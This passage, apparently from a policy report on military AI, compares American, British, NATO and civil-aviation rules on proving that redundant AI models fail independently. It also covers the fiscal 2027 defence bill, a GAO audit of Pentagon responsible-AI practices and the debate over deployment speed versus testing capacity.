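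The law defines a major system as one that has at least 500 users in the department a year, is in operational use, and is part of an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. A system with 20 operators at each airfield post would need to be in use at 25 posts to have enough users. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have few users, and that it is unclear how the department will assess them. They also object that the timetable is slow when companies release new frontier models many times a year.

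The same act requires a security framework that covers threats such as data poisoning, and the department must apply it to contractors. The framework could make corrupted datasets, one cause of shared failures, less likely, though it isn't a rule about combining models.

### British and NATO rules

Britain's Defence Standard 00-056 requires a contractor to produce a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. If the contractor relies on two models failing differently, it has to support that claim, and an assessor can reject it. The standard leaves the choice of evidence to the contractor, so one assessor might accept a list of design differences while another insists on a count of the cases where both models failed.

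The Ministry of Defence issued a directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. It binds the ministry's own organisations and makes senior officers responsible for how those organisations develop and use AI. It doesn't set a limit on how often redundant models may fail together.

NATO's members agreed on principles for AI in 2021. The reliability principle commits them to testing AI applications for safety and robustness throughout their life, within clearly defined uses. Another principle covers the ability to detect unintended consequences and switch a system off. These are political commitments, and each country decides how to carry them out. The European Union's AI Act, which applies in most European NATO countries, excludes systems used only for military purposes.

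### How civil aviation treats independence

For large airliners, American and European regulators require that no single failure be catastrophic and that catastrophic failures be extremely improbable, which usually means less than once in a billion flight hours. Suppose two units each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the aircraft is lost only if both fail in the same hour. If the units are independent, both fail together about once in 10 billion hours, which is within the limit. If 1% of their failures have a common cause, both fail together about once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the limit.

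To guard against this, manufacturers carry out a common mode analysis. Engineers check each place where the safety calculation assumes that two things fail independently, and look for a single cause that could make both fail. They consider shared power, location, maintenance, software and requirements.

Independence also affects how rigorously the manufacturer must develop each component. A function whose failure would be catastrophic normally needs design assurance level A. If two independent components would both have to fail for that to happen, the manufacturer can develop both to level B, or one to level A and the other to level C. Components that aren't independent get no such credit. The researchers behind the runway sign system relied on this kind of credit when they claimed level C for two level-D networks.

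Aviation's method has its own weakness, because its evidence is mostly engineering arguments about how the components differ, not counts of how often they fail together. Aviation's software guidance, DO-178C, states that the degree of difference between two versions of a program usually can't be measured. No test could run long enough to directly measure joint failures that happen once in a billion hours.

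AI models fail far more often than aircraft systems, so testers can measure some of what aviation engineers have to support by argument. An armed force could adopt aviation's principle that the supplier must justify independence before getting credit for it, and require a count of the times the models failed together as part of the justification. None of the American military rules in the table does this.

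### The fiscal 2027 bill

Congress had not finished the fiscal 2027 defence authorization act by early December 2026, so none of its AI provisions was law. The House passed its version on 22 July. Eight days earlier, a Senate vote to begin debate had failed over military action against Iran and the size of the budget, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Staff started reconciling the two chambers' texts in September anyway. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still described enactment as likely, probably after negotiators removed or changed some of the House's more partisan provisions.

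The act's text was not yet final on 1 December, when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers were trying to add limits on chip exports. A few days later, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described doubts about whether the act would support a new command for autonomous warfare.

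A House subcommittee made two proposals in May that would affect the testing of AI models. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* includes an official summary of them.

- Section 1512 would create a framework for quickly approving and deploying new models on the department's shared AI platforms. The summary calls for speed but gives no number of days.
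- Section 1513 would update Directive 3000.09 and related policies. The new rules would also cover AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, and would set requirements for testing, human involvement and rapid revalidation.

The second proposal could bring the planner's language model under the weapons-autonomy rules. Rapid revalidation also matters for combined models, because the old joint failure rate no longer applies once one model is replaced. But the summary doesn't mention redundancy or independence, so testers might revalidate only the model that changed.

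MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reported that the rapid-deployment framework was still in the bill the full committee approved on 4 June. It is less clear whether either proposal was in the version the House passed. MeriTalk's July summary mentions neither, but it may have omitted sections that were still in the bill. The Senate committee's version takes a different approach to deployment and would set up a department-wide "ecosystem" for AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*.

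A fast-deployment rule could leave too little time for joint tests. If it gave testers 30 days from a model's public release, showing a joint failure rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about three weeks at the earlier pace of one image a minute, leaving nine days for fault injection and trials with operators. Testers could work faster with stored recordings, and most office uses of a chatbot don't need such a low failure rate. A deadline would do more harm if officials treated approval for office work as evidence that a model was ready for use in a weapon.

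A third proposal, which did reach the House-passed bill, would create a programme to record and analyse AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. If reports included every model's output, the programme could gradually provide the data now missing on failures shared by models in military systems.

### What federal auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a review of the Pentagon's responsible-AI work on 14 October 2026. It surveyed officials on ten of the more than 300 projects that use AI. The ten included tools for identifying targets, processing surveillance data and supporting tactical decisions.

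The auditors compared the projects with six tenets from a 2021 department memo. The tenets encourage verification and real-time monitoring. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements didn't align with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

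These answers don't show that anyone broke a binding rule. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets came in a memo rather than a department instruction, though people building AI at the Pentagon understood them to be important. She also said some projects were at an early stage, so an official might reasonably not yet know how monitoring would work. Most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to apply the tenets.

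Ten projects are also too few to estimate a rate for the whole department. Even if the auditors had picked them at random, three out of ten would be consistent with a department-wide rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The uncertainty about monitoring still matters for any system with several models, because such a system needs continuing random checks of the answers its models agree on.

The auditors also found that the office responsible for helping projects apply the tenets was understaffed. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's 2022 plan were incomplete in April. A working council meant to help parts of the department share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August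 2025. Four of those parts told the auditors that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during that time.

The department agreed to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. It had done neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after publication, too soon to call it a failure. Officials had also told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while their office was being reorganised, which is more worrying.

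### Is delay more dangerous than imperfect testing?

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in his January 2026 AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". By alignment he presumably meant how well a system does what its users intend. In a speech at SpaceX that month, he called it unacceptable that the Pentagon's staffing and committee cycles took months and years. In June, President Trump issued NSPM-11, an order to bring in new models quickly from several vendors.

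Hegseth's view is strongest where the alternative is no protection at all. If the airfield has no detector, a model that misses 5% of drones is a large improvement, and every month of further testing leaves the fuel store exposed. Patriot's record against enemy missiles in 2003 was good, despite its serious faults. Taiwan's F-16V pilots were still flying without a ground-collision system in 2026, twelve years after the US Air Force began using one.

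The argument for speed is weaker when a tested system is already in place. An airfield with one tested model can keep using it while testers examine a second, so waiting only delays whatever extra protection the second might give. Nobody knows how much that is until the two are tested together. To show that speed is worth the risk, the department would need estimates of the harm from delay and from errors, and it doesn't appear to have published either.

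Poor organisation can also cause delay. The GAO argues that responsible-AI practices help the department adopt AI faster, and the council's long break is some evidence for this. In a December 2025 review of weapons testing in general, the GAO found that the department's policies didn't fully reflect the practices of companies that develop complex products quickly. Those companies involve testers early, test repeatedly and collect user feedback throughout. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that the department agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The comparison has limits because companies don't have to test their products against an enemy who is trying to defeat them, but it suggests that more testing doesn't always delay delivery.

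Critics argue that the department has added AI faster than it has added people to evaluate it. Kane and Chaudhry raised this objection to the vendor agreements of May 2026. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that effective testing helps ensure that systems work as intended and that operators understand their limits. He thought the staff shortage could make it harder to teach the force about AI.

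The vacancies in the Responsible AI Division are only indirect evidence for the critics, because the division mainly coordinates and advises, and most testers work elsewhere. Hegseth gave them more direct evidence in May 2025, when he ordered the office that oversees operational testing across the armed services to shrink from 94 people to 46. He presented this as removing duplication, since the services run most of the trials themselves. But the cut came shortly before the department began a rapid expansion of AI.

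The workload is also about to grow. Section 1533 leaves seven months between the deadlines for the framework and the assessments. If only 30 of the department's 300 or more AI projects counted as major systems, it would have to assess about one a week, in addition to any joint tests.

The critics have the stronger argument about testing capacity, although a precise comparison would require figures for how many people test AI and how many systems they test. Hiring more testers would not be enough if programmes don't act on the results. The Patriot identification system performed poorly in many training exercises before the 2003 war, but the army still sent it to Iraq.
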